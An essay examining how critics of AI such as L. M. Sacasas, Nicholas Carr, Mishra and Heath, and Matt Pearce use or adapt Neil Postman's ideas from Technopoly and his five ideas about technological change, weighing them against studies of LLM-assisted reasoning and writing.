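# How AI critics use Neil Postman's critique of technology

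## Postman's claims about technology and computers

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American critic of education, media and technology who taught at New York University from 1959. He held a chair there in media ecology, the study of communication technologies as environments that shape how people think and live together. Two of his twenty or so books matter most here. *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) is about what television did to public discussion, and *Technopoly* (1992) is about a society that lets technology set its goals. He died nineteen years before ChatGPT was released, so he never saw a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to respond to and produce language.

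Critics of AI still quote Postman. Girdham notes in *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'* that his name now often comes up in connection with AI. Those who draw on Postman include the essayist L. M. Sacasas, the technology writer Nicholas Carr, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. They don't all use the same ideas of his, and some change the ideas they use.

### Five ideas about technological change

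Postman's shortest statement of his views is *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, a talk he gave in Denver on March 28, 1998. According to Zimmer's *Neil Postman* (2008), the audience was a gathering of theologians and religious leaders.

Postman first argues that every technology is a trade-off. The car, for example, gave people mobility but also polluted the air and choked cities. He says people readily ask what a new technology will do but seldom ask what it will undo. *Technopoly* opens with Plato's story of King Thamus, who saw only harm in writing, which Postman considers the opposite error. These points are hard to dispute. But Postman also claims that the greater a technology's wonders, the greater its harm, and he gives no real argument for this. Eyeglasses, which *Technopoly* lists among the inventions of the Middle Ages, seem to have brought a large benefit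 and very little harm. He had been more careful in a 1990 speech, excerpted in Elon University's collection of old predictions, where he said that a technology sometimes creates more than it destroys and sometimes the reverse.

Technology also helps some people and harms others. Computers helped armies, airlines, banks, tax offices and physicists, but Postman says they brought steelworkers, bakers and dentists junk mail, closer surveillance and decisions that nobody could explain to them. The winners often persuade the losers to be enthusiastic about the technology. He compares schoolteachers who welcome television to a blacksmith who praises the automobile and expects it to bring him business. In *Technopoly* he credits this idea to Harold Innis, a founder of communication studies, who wrote of the "knowledge monopolies" that form around an important technology.

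Postman also argues that technology is biased, meaning that it favors some habits and values whatever its users intend. Later writers call this non-neutrality. Extending the proverb about the man with a hammer, he says that to a person with a computer, everything looks like data. His best example, from *Technopoly*, involves no machine. In 1792 a Cambridge tutor named William Farish suggested giving marks to students' papers. Once people were used to putting a number on the quality of a thought, Postman argues, it seemed natural to put numbers on intelligence, creativity or sanity as well. Farish presumably wanted none of this. Similarly, the Benedictine monks who built mechanical clocks to keep their prayers regular did not expect that merchants and workmen would be living by them by the middle of the fourteenth century.

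Postman calls technological change "ecological" because he thinks a new technology alters the whole culture rather than adding one thing to it. He compares it to a drop of red dye, which colors all the water in a beaker. By 1500, in his example, the printing press had made Europe a different place. He therefore considers the question of whether children learn mathematics better from computers or textbooks a distraction from how computers change the idea of learning. He thinks the people in Princeton who developed standardized tests changed American education more than the philosopher John Dewey did, because schools rearranged the curriculum to suit the tests.

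"It changes everything" is hard to check, though, because almost any later change can count in its favor, and Postman doesn't say what would count against it. He also qualifies the claim in the same talk, conceding that a new technology leaves some people unaffected. It would be more defensible to say that a technology's effects spread well beyond the use people adopted it for, and his examples support that.

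The last of the five is that people come to see technologies as natural, and so don't try to control them. Postman calls such technologies "mythic", a word he borrows from the French critic Roland Barthes. He asked his students when the alphabet was invented, and the question astonished them, as if he had asked when clouds or trees were invented. He says an average American would take a proposal to broadcast television only from five until eleven in the evening as a proposal to change the time of sunrise.

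Postman's critics often accuse him of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change largely by itself. Some of his sentences sound determinist. In *Technopoly* he writes that a technology's structure largely determines its uses, and that once a culture admits a technology, "it plays out its hand". Yet he told the Denver audience that technology's capacity for good or evil "rests entirely on human awareness". Taken literally, the two statements conflict. I think the most sensible reading is that Postman believed a technology runs its course where people treat it as given, but that they have some chance of changing that course if they notice it early.

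### Three kinds of culture

The Denver talk discusses technologies one at a time, while *Technopoly* gives a longer account of their combined effects. The book divides cultures into three kinds: tool-using cultures, technocracies and technopolies. The division depends mainly on whether a culture's beliefs govern its tools or its tools govern its beliefs, and little on how many tools it has.

In a tool-using culture, people's beliefs govern how they use their tools. Medieval Europe had mills, cathedrals and clocks, but people relied on theology to decide what was worth doing, and Pope Innocent II could forbid the use of the crossbow against Christians. Postman says every culture was a tool-using culture until the seventeenth century.

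In a technocracy, tools are central, and religion, custom and politics have to adapt to them. Postman says this change began when knowledge separated from theology. The astronomer Johannes Kepler held that the opinions of saints mattered in theology but not in the study of nature. Galileo then used his telescope to find facts that the Church could not fit into its teaching, and Francis Bacon concluded that the purpose of science is to improve human life through invention. Postman places the first true technocracy in England in the later eighteenth century, beginning with either Watt's steam engine (1765) or Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Older beliefs survived under technocracy. Nineteenth-century Americans built cotton mills but still believed in sin, family loyalty and the wisdom of the old, and Postman sees Mark Twain as attached to both the technological and the traditional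 world.

Technopoly is Postman's name for a culture that takes its goals and its standards of truth from technology and no longer sees alternatives. The alternatives become "invisible and therefore irrelevant" without being banned, because words such as truth, family, privacy and intelligence have taken on meanings that fit the technology. Postman admits that any starting date is arbitrary, but he picks the autumn of 1910, when witnesses at federal hearings on railroad freight rates promoted the "scientific management" of Frederick W. Taylor, an engineer who developed a system for making factory work efficient. By 1992, in Postman's view, the United States was the only technopoly in the world.

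Postman gives several reasons why technopoly arose in the United States, including the American taste for novelty, bold industrialists, the obvious success of modern conveniences, and a century of thinkers from Darwin to Freud who had weakened older beliefs. He writes most about information. Before the telegraph, news traveled no faster than a train, about thirty-five miles an hour, and people mostly sought it for some purpose. Afterwards, newspapers could sell news for its speed and the distance it had traveled. Societies had always had institutions that kept some information out. Courts exclude hearsay, for example, and universities offer no courses in astrology. When there is too much information for these institutions to filter, people turn to technical filters, which produce still more information and fail in turn. Postman therefore also defines technopoly as what happens to a society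 when its defenses against information glut have broken down.

Postman concedes that no classification of history on this scale fits the facts neatly, and he supplies counterexamples. The stirrup, for instance, made mounted combat possible and reshaped feudal society in an age when beliefs were supposed to control technology. His claim that alternatives to technopoly have vanished is even weaker, since he himself describes Americans who live by one, letting the Bible decide which books they read and what their children study. It seems better to treat technopoly as a tendency that can be stronger or weaker, and Postman comes close to this view in his final chapter, where he writes of a "developing" technopoly.

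### Computers and the people who use them

In 1985 Postman still considered the computer an overrated technology, but by October 1990 he was treating it as a powerful one. That month he gave the speech *Informing Ourselves to Death* to the German Informatics Society in Stuttgart, at a meeting sponsored by IBM's German branch. He said that computers have "an agenda and an unmistakable message".

In *Technopoly*, Postman follows J. David Bolter's book *Turing's Man* in arguing that the computer leads people to think of themselves as "information processors" and of nature as information to process. He says people begin by claiming that humans are in some respects like machines, then that they are little else but machines, then that they are machines, and finally that machines are human. His example of the final step is John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and said that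 his thermostat had three beliefs, namely that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Postman objects that this works only if "belief" means what a thing does, regardless of any state of mind. He thought this sort of silent change, in which a word stays in use but its meaning changes, was the most dangerous.

Postman finds that newspapers, too, described computers as if they were alive. When a rogue program clogged thousands of networked computers in November 1988, reporters wrote of infection, quarantine and vaccines. Postman argues that if a computer can fall ill, it can also decide things and make mistakes, and then nobody at the bank is to blame when "the computers are down". He uses the psychologist Stanley Milgram's term "agentic shift" for the way people hand responsibility for an outcome to something more abstract than themselves. He admits that as a university administrator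 he sometimes fell back on "the computer shows", and that no one ever challenged him.

Postman also says that AI cannot produce a creature that understands or feels, because human mental life is rooted in biology and a machine can only simulate it. He draws on the philosopher John Searle and on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, but mostly he asserts the claim as "the plain fact". More capable programs don't prove him wrong, because his claim is about understanding. Someone who thinks that machines could understand may still worry about what happens to people who describe themselves as processors. Postman's worry about responsibility doesn't depend on any view about machine minds either.

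Postman's other large claim is that our serious problems don't come from a lack of information. Children starve, for example, even though everyone knows how to grow enough food. In the mid-1990s he told Clark, his interviewer in *Home Alone with Technology*, that the internet was like power steering, a useful extra that distracts people from harder problems. His claim about information is persuasive for famine but much less so for a disease that no one knows how to cure. Postman did grant that physicists could no longer do without computers.

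Postman also allows in *Technopoly* that his judgment on computers may need amending. When Clark described local networks that drew neighbors into town affairs, Postman said he would be the first person online to cheer if they really got people to meet face to face. Kaplan (1995), in *Postman*, complained that he grants both gains and losses but shows far more interest in the gloomy forecasts. That is a fair description of *Technopoly*. Postman defends this emphasis in the first chapter by saying that enthusiasts were already speaking for the gains everywhere.

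### The remedy

Postman says cultural critics are rarely good at solutions, and he describes his own proposal as a response and "hardly a solution". It has one part for individuals and one for schools.

Postman says the individual should become a "loving resistance fighter". Such a person loves the stories and symbols that once made the United States a hope to other countries, and resists through habits. They ignore a poll until they know what questions the pollsters asked, refuse to make efficiency the chief goal of human relations, and do not accept a calculation in place of a judgment. Above all, they keep their distance from every technology, whether an IQ test or a television set, so that it always looks "somewhat strange, never inevitable, never natural". This directly answers the fifth of the Denver ideas.

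Postman wants schools to teach the same distance from technology. He proposes a curriculum on the theme of humanity's ascent, adapted from Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, with every subject taught as history. Students would also study the philosophy of science, semantics (how people make meaning with words), the history of technology and comparative religion. Presumably, a student who has learned who invented a thing, and what people did before it, is less likely to mistake it for a part of nature. Postman has "no illusion" that this curriculum would halt technopoly, but he hopes it will start a serious conversation.

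Postman says very little about politics. *Technopoly* mentions legal restrictions on computer technology in a single sentence before moving on to the curriculum, and in the Denver talk he says that capitalists need to be watched and disciplined but not who should do it. Horning criticizes this gap in *The postman always rings twice*. He finds none of the five ideas especially disputable, but thinks they give people who invoke them the comfort of complaint and little guidance on the power of technology companies. I think Horning is right about the lack of guidance. Asking who wins and who loses is a reasonable way to start examining power, but Postman doesn't take it much further.

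### Citing Postman and resembling him

Some writers on AI cite Postman's claims without changing them. *Questions to evaluate technologies*, a blog post from January 2026, goes through the five Denver ideas and lists questions to ask about AI under each. Others cite a claim but change its meaning, as a writer would by using "technopoly" to mean the market power of a few companies, when Postman meant a condition of the whole culture. Still others make arguments similar to Postman's without citing him.

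Postman took many of his ideas from other people, so a critic's similarity to him is weak evidence of his influence. He found the idea that technologies have a bias in Marshall McLuhan's "The medium is the message" and in the proverb about the hammer, and he called it ancient wisdom. A critic who writes that AI is not neutral may have taken the idea from McLuhan, from Harold Innis, or from no particular source. A passage counts as borrowed from Postman only if it includes his name, one of his titles, or a phrase he coined. The phrases need checking too, because he took "technological modesty", his term for a proper restraint about what machines can do for us, from the social critic Paul Goodman.

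## Gains, losses and writing with language models: L. M. Sacasas

L. M. Sacasas writes *The Convivial Society*, a newsletter about technology, culture and moral life. He draws on Postman directly in *Re-sourcing the Mind* (2024), an essay about what people may lose when they let an LLM write for them. It begins with the same story from Plato's *Phaedrus* that opens *Technopoly*.

### Thamus and Theuth

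In Plato's dialogue, Socrates tells of an inventor-god named Theuth who shows his inventions to Thamus, a king of Egypt. Theuth promises that writing will improve the Egyptians' memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that an inventor is not the best judge of his own invention, and that writing will do the opposite. He says people will stop exercising their memory because they can rely on marks outside themselves. They will take in a lot of information without proper teaching, so they will look wise, know little and be a burden to society.

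Postman thinks Thamus was right about the losses. He says it is "demonstrable" that writing damaged memory and created false wisdom, but he doesn't show this. He calls Thamus a "one-eyed prophet" for believing that writing would be only a burden, when its benefits have been considerable. He adds that the modern world is full of zealous Theuths, who make the opposite mistake and can't imagine what a new technology will undo.

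Sacasas quotes this correction and accepts it. He says some readers treat Plato's story as the first moral panic about a technology and conclude that today's critics are mistaken too, but he points out that a critic of LLMs could be right even if Plato was wrong about writing. Other readers think Plato was basically right. Sacasas prefers Postman's advice to look at gains and losses together, but he admits this is hard amid hype and "criti-hype", criticism that takes the hype at face value.

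Sacasas only partly follows the advice. He grants that LLMs are an impressive technical achievement and that it is reasonable to let them handle forms, thoughtless school exercises and endless email, but nearly all the rest of the essay is about losses.

### The labor of articulation

Sacasas starts from the claim that searching for a word changes a thought, and sometimes produces it, rather than just labeling a thought or feeling that was already finished. He calls this search the labor of articulation, and acknowledges that the idea echoes the philosopher Charles Taylor. Because people usually articulate things for someone else, he thinks the work also ties them to others and demands honesty and attention.

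So someone who asks an LLM to write for them may also hand over part of their thinking. Sacasas describes this with a phrase from another philosopher, Talbot Brewer, who said that dependence on LLMs takes the self "out of play".

In the last step of his argument, Sacasas returns to Plato and argues that people need knowledge in memory to express themselves. Classical teachers of rhetoric made memory one of their five canons, partly, he thinks, because a speaker who remembers nothing has nothing to say. Writing began to move knowledge out of people's heads, and digital databases have moved much more of it. He says people who hold less in memory feel less able to express themselves, so they are more tempted to let an LLM do it.

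The claim about language is plausible, and Sacasas offers his own essay as an example, since he planned a brief note and it grew as he wrote. But the claim applies more to some kinds of writing than others, and filling in a change-of-address form teaches people little about themselves. People also articulate things in conversation, so someone who has talked a problem over for weeks may have worked out most of their thoughts before opening a chatbot. The claim about memory is weaker. It is a prediction about who will be tempted, and Sacasas gives no evidence for it. He also concedes that a feeling of inadequacy can have many sources.

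Sacasas's main example comes from the writer Matthew B. Crawford, who met a father who had used ChatGPT to craft a toast for his daughter's wedding. The example fits the claim about language well, because a father writing about his daughter has to decide what matters most to him about her, and he may not know until he tries. He skips that work if he types in her name and a few facts and reads out the result, but he still does most of it if he writes two pages himself and asks ChatGPT to cut them to one. Sacasas doesn't say which of these the father did.

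The toast is a poor example of the claim about memory, though, because the father presumably has decades of memories of his daughter. He more likely lacks confidence, and Sacasas himself says that many people find it intimidating to express themselves in public. Sacasas could answer that the father also lacks a stock of poems and speeches to draw on, but a good toast doesn't need one.

A psychotherapist who commented on the essay described a friend's husband who wanted the therapist's exact wording for a letter to his daughter. The therapist declined and instead listed things to cover, such as his love for her and any old grievances she still had. An LLM could help in the same way, so what users lose by writing with one depends a great deal on what they ask it for.

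Writing in a second language is a harder case for Sacasas. Suppose a Brazilian engineer has worked out in Portuguese why a bridge design is unsafe and has to explain it to colleagues in English. She has already done the labor of articulation. If an LLM translates her explanation, her colleagues can judge her argument and ignore her grammar. Choosing the English words herself might have sharpened the argument, and she may not notice if the translation makes a firm warning sound mild, but the gain still seems larger than these losses. The claim about memory is true of her only in the trivial sense that she knows fewer English words. The case would be different if she asked the LLM to decide what was wrong with the bridge.

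Sacasas has a good argument about writing in which people still have to work out what they think, or in which the reader wants that particular person's words. The argument doesn't extend to everything people write with LLMs, and his exemption for forms and email suggests he would agree.

### Experiments on reasoning and writing

Sacasas cites no experiments in the 2024 essay. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026), he links to two studies he found through Charley Johnson's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*.

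One of them is about reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles.

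The people who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they asked it and received a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were about 12 percentage points more confident than those who worked alone, even though roughly half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking.

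The 79.8% figure overstates the problem. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided, so some people who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and the gain from an accurate chatbot was larger. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that AI can improve judgment in many settings and that the key is knowing when it is doing your thinking for you. The experiment supports Sacasas's claim that people hand over thinking, but it doesn't test whether people form thoughts by finding words for them, because the answers were numbers.

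The other study is more directly about writing. As Charley Johnson describes it, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their colleagues had about 2,500 people write a short essay on a contested social question, some of them with an AI assistant that was secretly biased toward one side. Those who had the assistant ended up with opinions closer to that side, and warning them beforehand about the bias made no difference. Scientific American reported that the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text. This is striking because people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than most. But the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about ordinary use.

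Neither study shows what happens to the labor of articulation while someone writes. The best evidence on that comes from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that offered slanted sentences whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Right after each session, they showed the writer a replay and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. They also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The writer had no AI in 462 of those sessions.

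The interviews fit Sacasas's account well. People stopped looking for their own next idea and began judging the one on the screen. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues found in the logs that people who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after allowing for text they had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit or delete.

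They also described gains. Several admired the quality of the prose, and one agreed with points that had not come to mind while writing. Some deliberately kept the labor of articulation for themselves, including one who rejected a good suggestion to put the point differently. Much of the interruption came from the assistant's design, which put sentences in front of people who hadn't asked for them, whereas the father with the toast could choose when to open ChatGPT. The study is therefore good evidence that an LLM *can* take over the search for ideas and words, but it doesn't show how often this happens with a chatbot.

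Sacasas's claim about memory has the least support. According to Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat*, André Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. This suggests that relying on an LLM leaves people with less in memory. Sacasas makes the reverse claim, that a poorly stocked memory tempts people to use an LLM. Both effects could exist and reinforce each other, but Barcaui's trial tests only the first. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also raise the possibility that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient than people fear.

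### AI as an environment

By 2026 Sacasas had a broader complaint. He sided with Charley Johnson, who was responding to *Cognitive Uploading* by Steven Johnson, a co-founder of Google's research assistant NotebookLM. Steven Johnson argues that AI can give people more to think about. He imagines a student who reads the essential sources, drafts the whole paper herself and asks the AI what she is missing. Charley Johnson says the AI's choice of what to mention may still lead her somewhere she didn't choose to go. This objection goes further than Sacasas did in 2024. There is little wrong with the student's method by the standard of his essay from that year, since she keeps the labor of articulation.

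That risk is real, but it comes with every kind of help. Charley Johnson himself says that a librarian who hands over a stack of books has made an argument about what matters. He goes too far in concluding that using AI the right way is no protection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often.

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas says AI is an environment. People can pick up a tool and put it down, but an environment surrounds them and changes them however carefully they behave. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one.

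Sacasas also discusses Pope Leo's claim, in his encyclical on AI, that technology is not neutral because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Sacasas agrees with the writer Antón Barba-Kay that this still amounts to treating technology as neutral, because it makes everything depend on who is in charge. Postman makes the stronger claim that technology is not neutral no matter who is in charge.

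Sacasas doesn't mention Postman here, however. He quotes Marshall McLuhan for the idea that a medium matters more than its content, which McLuhan compared to the meat a burglar carries to distract the watchdog. He takes from Ivan Illich, a critic of modern institutions, the idea that the age of tools gave way in the mid-20th century to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside. The essay resembles Postman's account of ecological change, but McLuhan's influence is enough to explain that. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, Sacasas criticizes universities that require students to use AI and then present its spread as inevitable. This is close to Postman's warning about technologies that seem natural, but Sacasas cites Joseph Weizenbaum rather than Postman. The earlier *Apocalyptic AI* relies on the historian David Noble.

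He also moves away from Postman on substance. The June 2026 essay says almost nothing about gains, so the two-eyed view that he praised in 2024 is largely missing. Postman wanted schools to teach the history of technology so that students could see it from a distance. Sacasas doubts that such knowledge is enough. He rejects "media literacy in a cognitivist mode", meaning instruction that gives people correct ideas about media. He wants people to train their perception through an ascetic discipline, as Illich proposed, but gives few details of what they would do. Postman's "loving resistance fighter" also practices a discipline of sorts, but it depends on the detachment that Sacasas, following Illich, thinks a system makes impossible.

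In a strong objection posted under the essay, a longtime reader asked what training can achieve if smartphones deform even the most vigilant user and AI deforms the diligent. An ascetic discipline makes sense only if it changes the outcome. And if it teaches people what to refuse and when, it closely resembles learning to use AI wisely, which is the advice Sacasas wants to drop.

Sacasas could reply that abstaining from something is different from using it carefully. That would help with a chatbot, which people can close, but much less with an environment. It would be better to weaken the original claim and say that AI influences everyone somewhat and that practice reduces the influence. The experiments fit this version. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of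 the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. In the study of slanted assistants, warnings had no effect. The two studies used different tasks, and the payments may have mattered as much as the feedback, but together they give Sacasas some reason to prefer practice to instruction. However, this kind of feedback isn't available for writing such as a father's toast, because nobody can tell him after each sentence whether it is correct.

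### Postman's ideas in the classroom

The education researchers Punya Mishra and Marie Heath (2024) stay much closer to Postman. In *The (Neil) Postman Always Rings Twice*, they turn the five ideas from his Denver talk into questions about generative AI for teachers and students. Under trade-offs, for example, they ask what learners give up if they can produce work without a struggle. They are thinking of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which they describe as the space between confusion and understanding. Their concern resembles Sacasas's worry about articulation, but they apply it to learning in general. They also retell Plato's complaint about writing, and note that they are doing so in writing, for people who are probably reading on a screen.

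Mishra and Heath change some of Postman's ideas. They keep his meaning of "bias" when they predict that generative AI will overemphasize social interaction, as television overemphasized images. But they also use the word for ordinary prejudice, such as the racial and social biases that AI systems pick up from their training data. They say much more than Postman did about who holds power, including the few large companies that released these systems with little public discussion. This partly fills the gap that Horning complained of.

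Their account of ecological change is more specific than Postman's, and easier to check. They say that film never transformed teaching as its promoters predicted in the 1930s, but that it changed society so much that schools had to start teaching students to view films critically. They expect generative AI to affect schools in the same indirect way, though they call their predictions "extremely speculative".

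Mishra and Heath want schools to teach students about AI as well as with it, which is close to Postman's own remedy and to the media literacy that Sacasas distrusts. In *Tempted by the False God of Convenience* (The Dispatch, 2025), Nathan Beacom also applies the five ideas to AI, but he is more concerned with private life. He thinks the idea built into AI may be that difficulty is an evil to remove, and he worries about people who use it to write love letters or to mourn a relative. In *Neil Postman on AI and education* (2025), Fallon writes the speech he imagines Postman giving on AI, in which Postman warns teachers not to trade intellectual struggle for efficiency.

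Mishra and Heath are least faithful to Postman on his last point, that people shouldn't treat technologies as part of nature. They rename it "technologies are fictions" and argue that people can redesign whatever they have designed. Yet they write in their conclusion that generative AI is clearly "here to stay", which is the sort of assumption Postman wanted students to question.

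## Technopoly, efficiency and machine judgment: Nicholas Carr and others

Postman used "technopoly" to mean a culture that takes its goals and standards of truth from technology. He believed that such a culture treats efficiency as the highest goal and considers calculation better than human judgment, and he traced both beliefs to Frederick W. Taylor's scientific management. At the Midvale steel plant in Philadelphia, Taylor divided each machinist's job into small steps, timed different ways of doing them and wrote exact instructions. The machinists complained that this made them little more than automatons, but the factory's productivity rose sharply. Taylor hoped to replace rules of thumb with the "one best method" in every trade.

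In *Technopoly*, Postman sums up Taylor's system as six assumptions:

- Efficiency is the main goal of human work and thought, and perhaps the only one.
- Technical calculation is better than human judgment in every respect.
- Nobody can rely on human judgment, because it is lax, ambiguous and needlessly complicated.
- Subjectivity gets in the way of clear thinking.
- Anything that people can't measure either doesn't exist or has no value.
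- Experts are the best people to guide and run citizens' affairs.

An opponent of the system wrote this list, and few managers would endorse it unchanged. It also combines a claim about what people should want, that efficiency matters most, with the claim that calculation is better than judgment, which researchers can partly test by comparing their accuracy. A hospital could trust a computer's diagnoses without believing that efficiency is the purpose of medicine.

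### Carr on Google

Nicholas Carr quotes Postman's list in *The Shallows* (2010), a book about what the internet does to reading and thinking. He says the list describes Google remarkably well, except that Google would have software algorithms guide people's affairs instead of experts. Carr thinks Taylor would have agreed with Google if he had had powerful computers. Carr names both Postman and *Technopoly*, so the borrowing is explicit.

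Carr's evidence fits the assumptions about efficiency and measurement. Google tested forty-one shades of blue on a toolbar to see which drew the most clicks. Marissa Mayer, then an executive there, said that web design had become more of a science than an art, and another manager said the aim was to get users "in and out really quickly". Carr adds that Google has a commercial reason to want this, because it earns its money from advertisements and can show more of them, and collect more data, when people move quickly from page to page. Postman rarely looks at commercial motives, which is one of Horning's complaints about him.

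The claim that algorithms replace judgment fits Google less well. Carr writes that its search engine originally ranked pages by counting the links to them and giving more weight to links from important pages. Each link was somebody's decision that a page was worth visiting. The algorithm therefore combined the judgments of many people, most of them not experts, and it took authority away from editors and librarians more than from people in general. The test of the blues also required some judgment, because someone at Google had to decide that clicks were what mattered before they could be used to choose a shade.

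Carr is more moderate than Postman about efficiency itself. He says Google deserves its popularity, and that a well-rounded mind needs time for both quick searching and idle contemplation. He complains that people are losing the balance between the two.

### Carr on AI

In writing about AI, Carr extends this argument but draws on other thinkers. He opens "Dead Labor, Dead Speech" (2024), on his old blog, Rough Type, with Karl Marx's idea that capital is "dead labor" because machines embody people's earlier work. Carr calls the output of LLMs "dead speech" because its raw material is what living people wrote, drew and sang. He also borrows Marx's comparison of capital to a vampire, saying that the models would fall silent without human culture to feed on. Carr's analogy shows that LLMs depend on people, but it is less effective at showing that LLMs harm them. A worker who spends an hour at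 a machine has lost the hour, whereas a poet still has the poem after a company has trained a model on it. The poet may lose readers or income, but that is a claim about markets and needs separate evidence.

Another post on the blog from the same year comes much closer to Postman. Carr writes that for nearly two centuries people have applied industrial ideals such as efficiency and productivity to speech. Machines first sped up the delivery of messages, then software began choosing which ones people see, and now LLMs write them. His example is a feature Apple was preparing for the iPhone, which rewrites a message in a chosen style. When a reporter tried it on a note to her mother, it changed "I'll be home tomorrow" to "I anticipate returning home tomorrow". Carr expects people to use software to write condolences and wedding vows too.

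Postman would have recognized the complaint, but the example illustrates it poorly. The new note is longer than the old one and took an extra step to produce, so the feature didn't improve efficiency. People probably use such a feature because they worry about how they sound. Efficiency better explains why the clergyman Carr heard about gets help from AI with his sermons.

Carr makes a stronger case about schoolwork. In *The Myth of Automated Learning*, Nielsen (2025) quotes at length from Carr's essay of the same name, where Carr says that a student's paper is only a proxy for the work of reading sources, weighing evidence and forming an argument. Once the teacher has graded the paper, the student can throw it away. AI produces the paper without the work, so, Carr writes, "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student". His worry overlaps with Sacasas's about writing, but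 Carr is concerned with everything a student does before and during the writing.

The argument also resembles Postman's story about William Farish, the Cambridge tutor who proposed giving marks to students' papers. But Postman dislikes putting a number on the quality of a thought, while Carr accepts the graded paper as a reasonable measure as long as students have to learn something to produce it. The obvious response for teachers is then to find a better measure, such as questioning students in person. Carr quotes a student who can't stop using ChatGPT and is "learning NOTHING", but Barcaui's trial, in which undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT remembered less, is better evidence for his argument.

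Carr also thinks AI companies have changed the meaning of "intelligence". *Against Compression* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes his suggestion that AGI (artificial general intelligence) really means "artificial generalizing intelligence". Carr means an ability to find patterns and derive rules from them, without imagination, critical thinking, contemplation or a sense of beauty. He accuses AI's makers of reducing intelligence to what their machines can do and then calling the machines intelligent. Postman objected in the same way to John McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. But Postman's objection was only about what the word "belief" means, while Carr's depends on a list of things AI can't do, and such lists tend to get shorter.

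Carr's debt to Postman is clearer when he talks about digital media in general. In the interview McKay published as *Familiarity Breeds Contempt (And Other Underappreciated Consequences of Digital Communication)*, McKay was the first to mention Postman, as one of the thinkers who took up ideas like those of Charles Horton Cooley, a sociologist who wrote of "social media" in 1897. Carr, who was discussing the speed of online communication, then said that he was following Cooley, McLuhan and Postman in looking at the technology itself.

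Lucas, in *The Critical Net Critic*, says that Carr restated the worries of Lewis Mumford, McLuhan and Postman about the fate of the book and supported them with neuroscience. In 2015 the Media Ecology Association gave Carr its Neil Postman Award for Career Achievement in Public Intellectual Activity, according to Family Action Network's *Nicholas Carr*. The passage on Google is evidence that Postman influenced Carr's work, while the award shows only that media ecologists valued it.

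### Pearce and ELIZA

The journalist Matt Pearce borrows from *Technopoly* more directly. (Roughly) Daily's *The clearest way to see through a culture* (June 2026) reprints long extracts from a post in which Pearce says he learned from the book about ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA could play a psychotherapist by turning words a person typed into a question or a prompt. When one woman typed that men were all alike, it asked in what way. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

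Pearce thinks these reactions explain almost everything about AI hype, and he connects them to people who fall in love with chatbots today. They do help explain the romances, because ELIZA understood nothing, so its users' feelings must have come from them and from the form of a conversation. But the secretary's request for privacy is weaker evidence of delusion than Weizenbaum and Pearce suppose, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary is listening.

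The example of ELIZA also doesn't explain why people value a program that does useful work. A programmer who asks an LLM for code and finds that it runs hasn't imagined the program's usefulness. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* recounts that Weizenbaum spent much of his later life reminding people that machines were less clever than their promoters said and were never really listening. Machines have since become far more capable, and only his point about listening still has much force.

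Pearce also draws on *Technopoly*'s account of how long societies had to adjust to print. Postman says that no important technology changed the form, volume or speed of information between the early seventeenth century and the telegraph, so Western societies had more than two hundred years to adjust. They used the time to develop schools, newspapers and representative government. Pearce contrasts this with the past three decades, which brought the open web, social media, short videos and chatbots in quick succession. He calls Postman's outlook "technoconservatism", because it aims to preserve humanism, social cohesion and a shared sense of history.

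The contrast is fair, but Postman exaggerates the calm. *The Times* of London began printing by steam in 1814, thirty years before Samuel Morse's famous telegraph message, and steam presses greatly increased the volume of print. Pearce is also quick to link new media to falling test scores, which could have several other causes. His broader point still holds despite both objections. Courts and schools need years to work out rules of evidence or a curriculum, and AI systems now change faster than that.

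### A test from medicine

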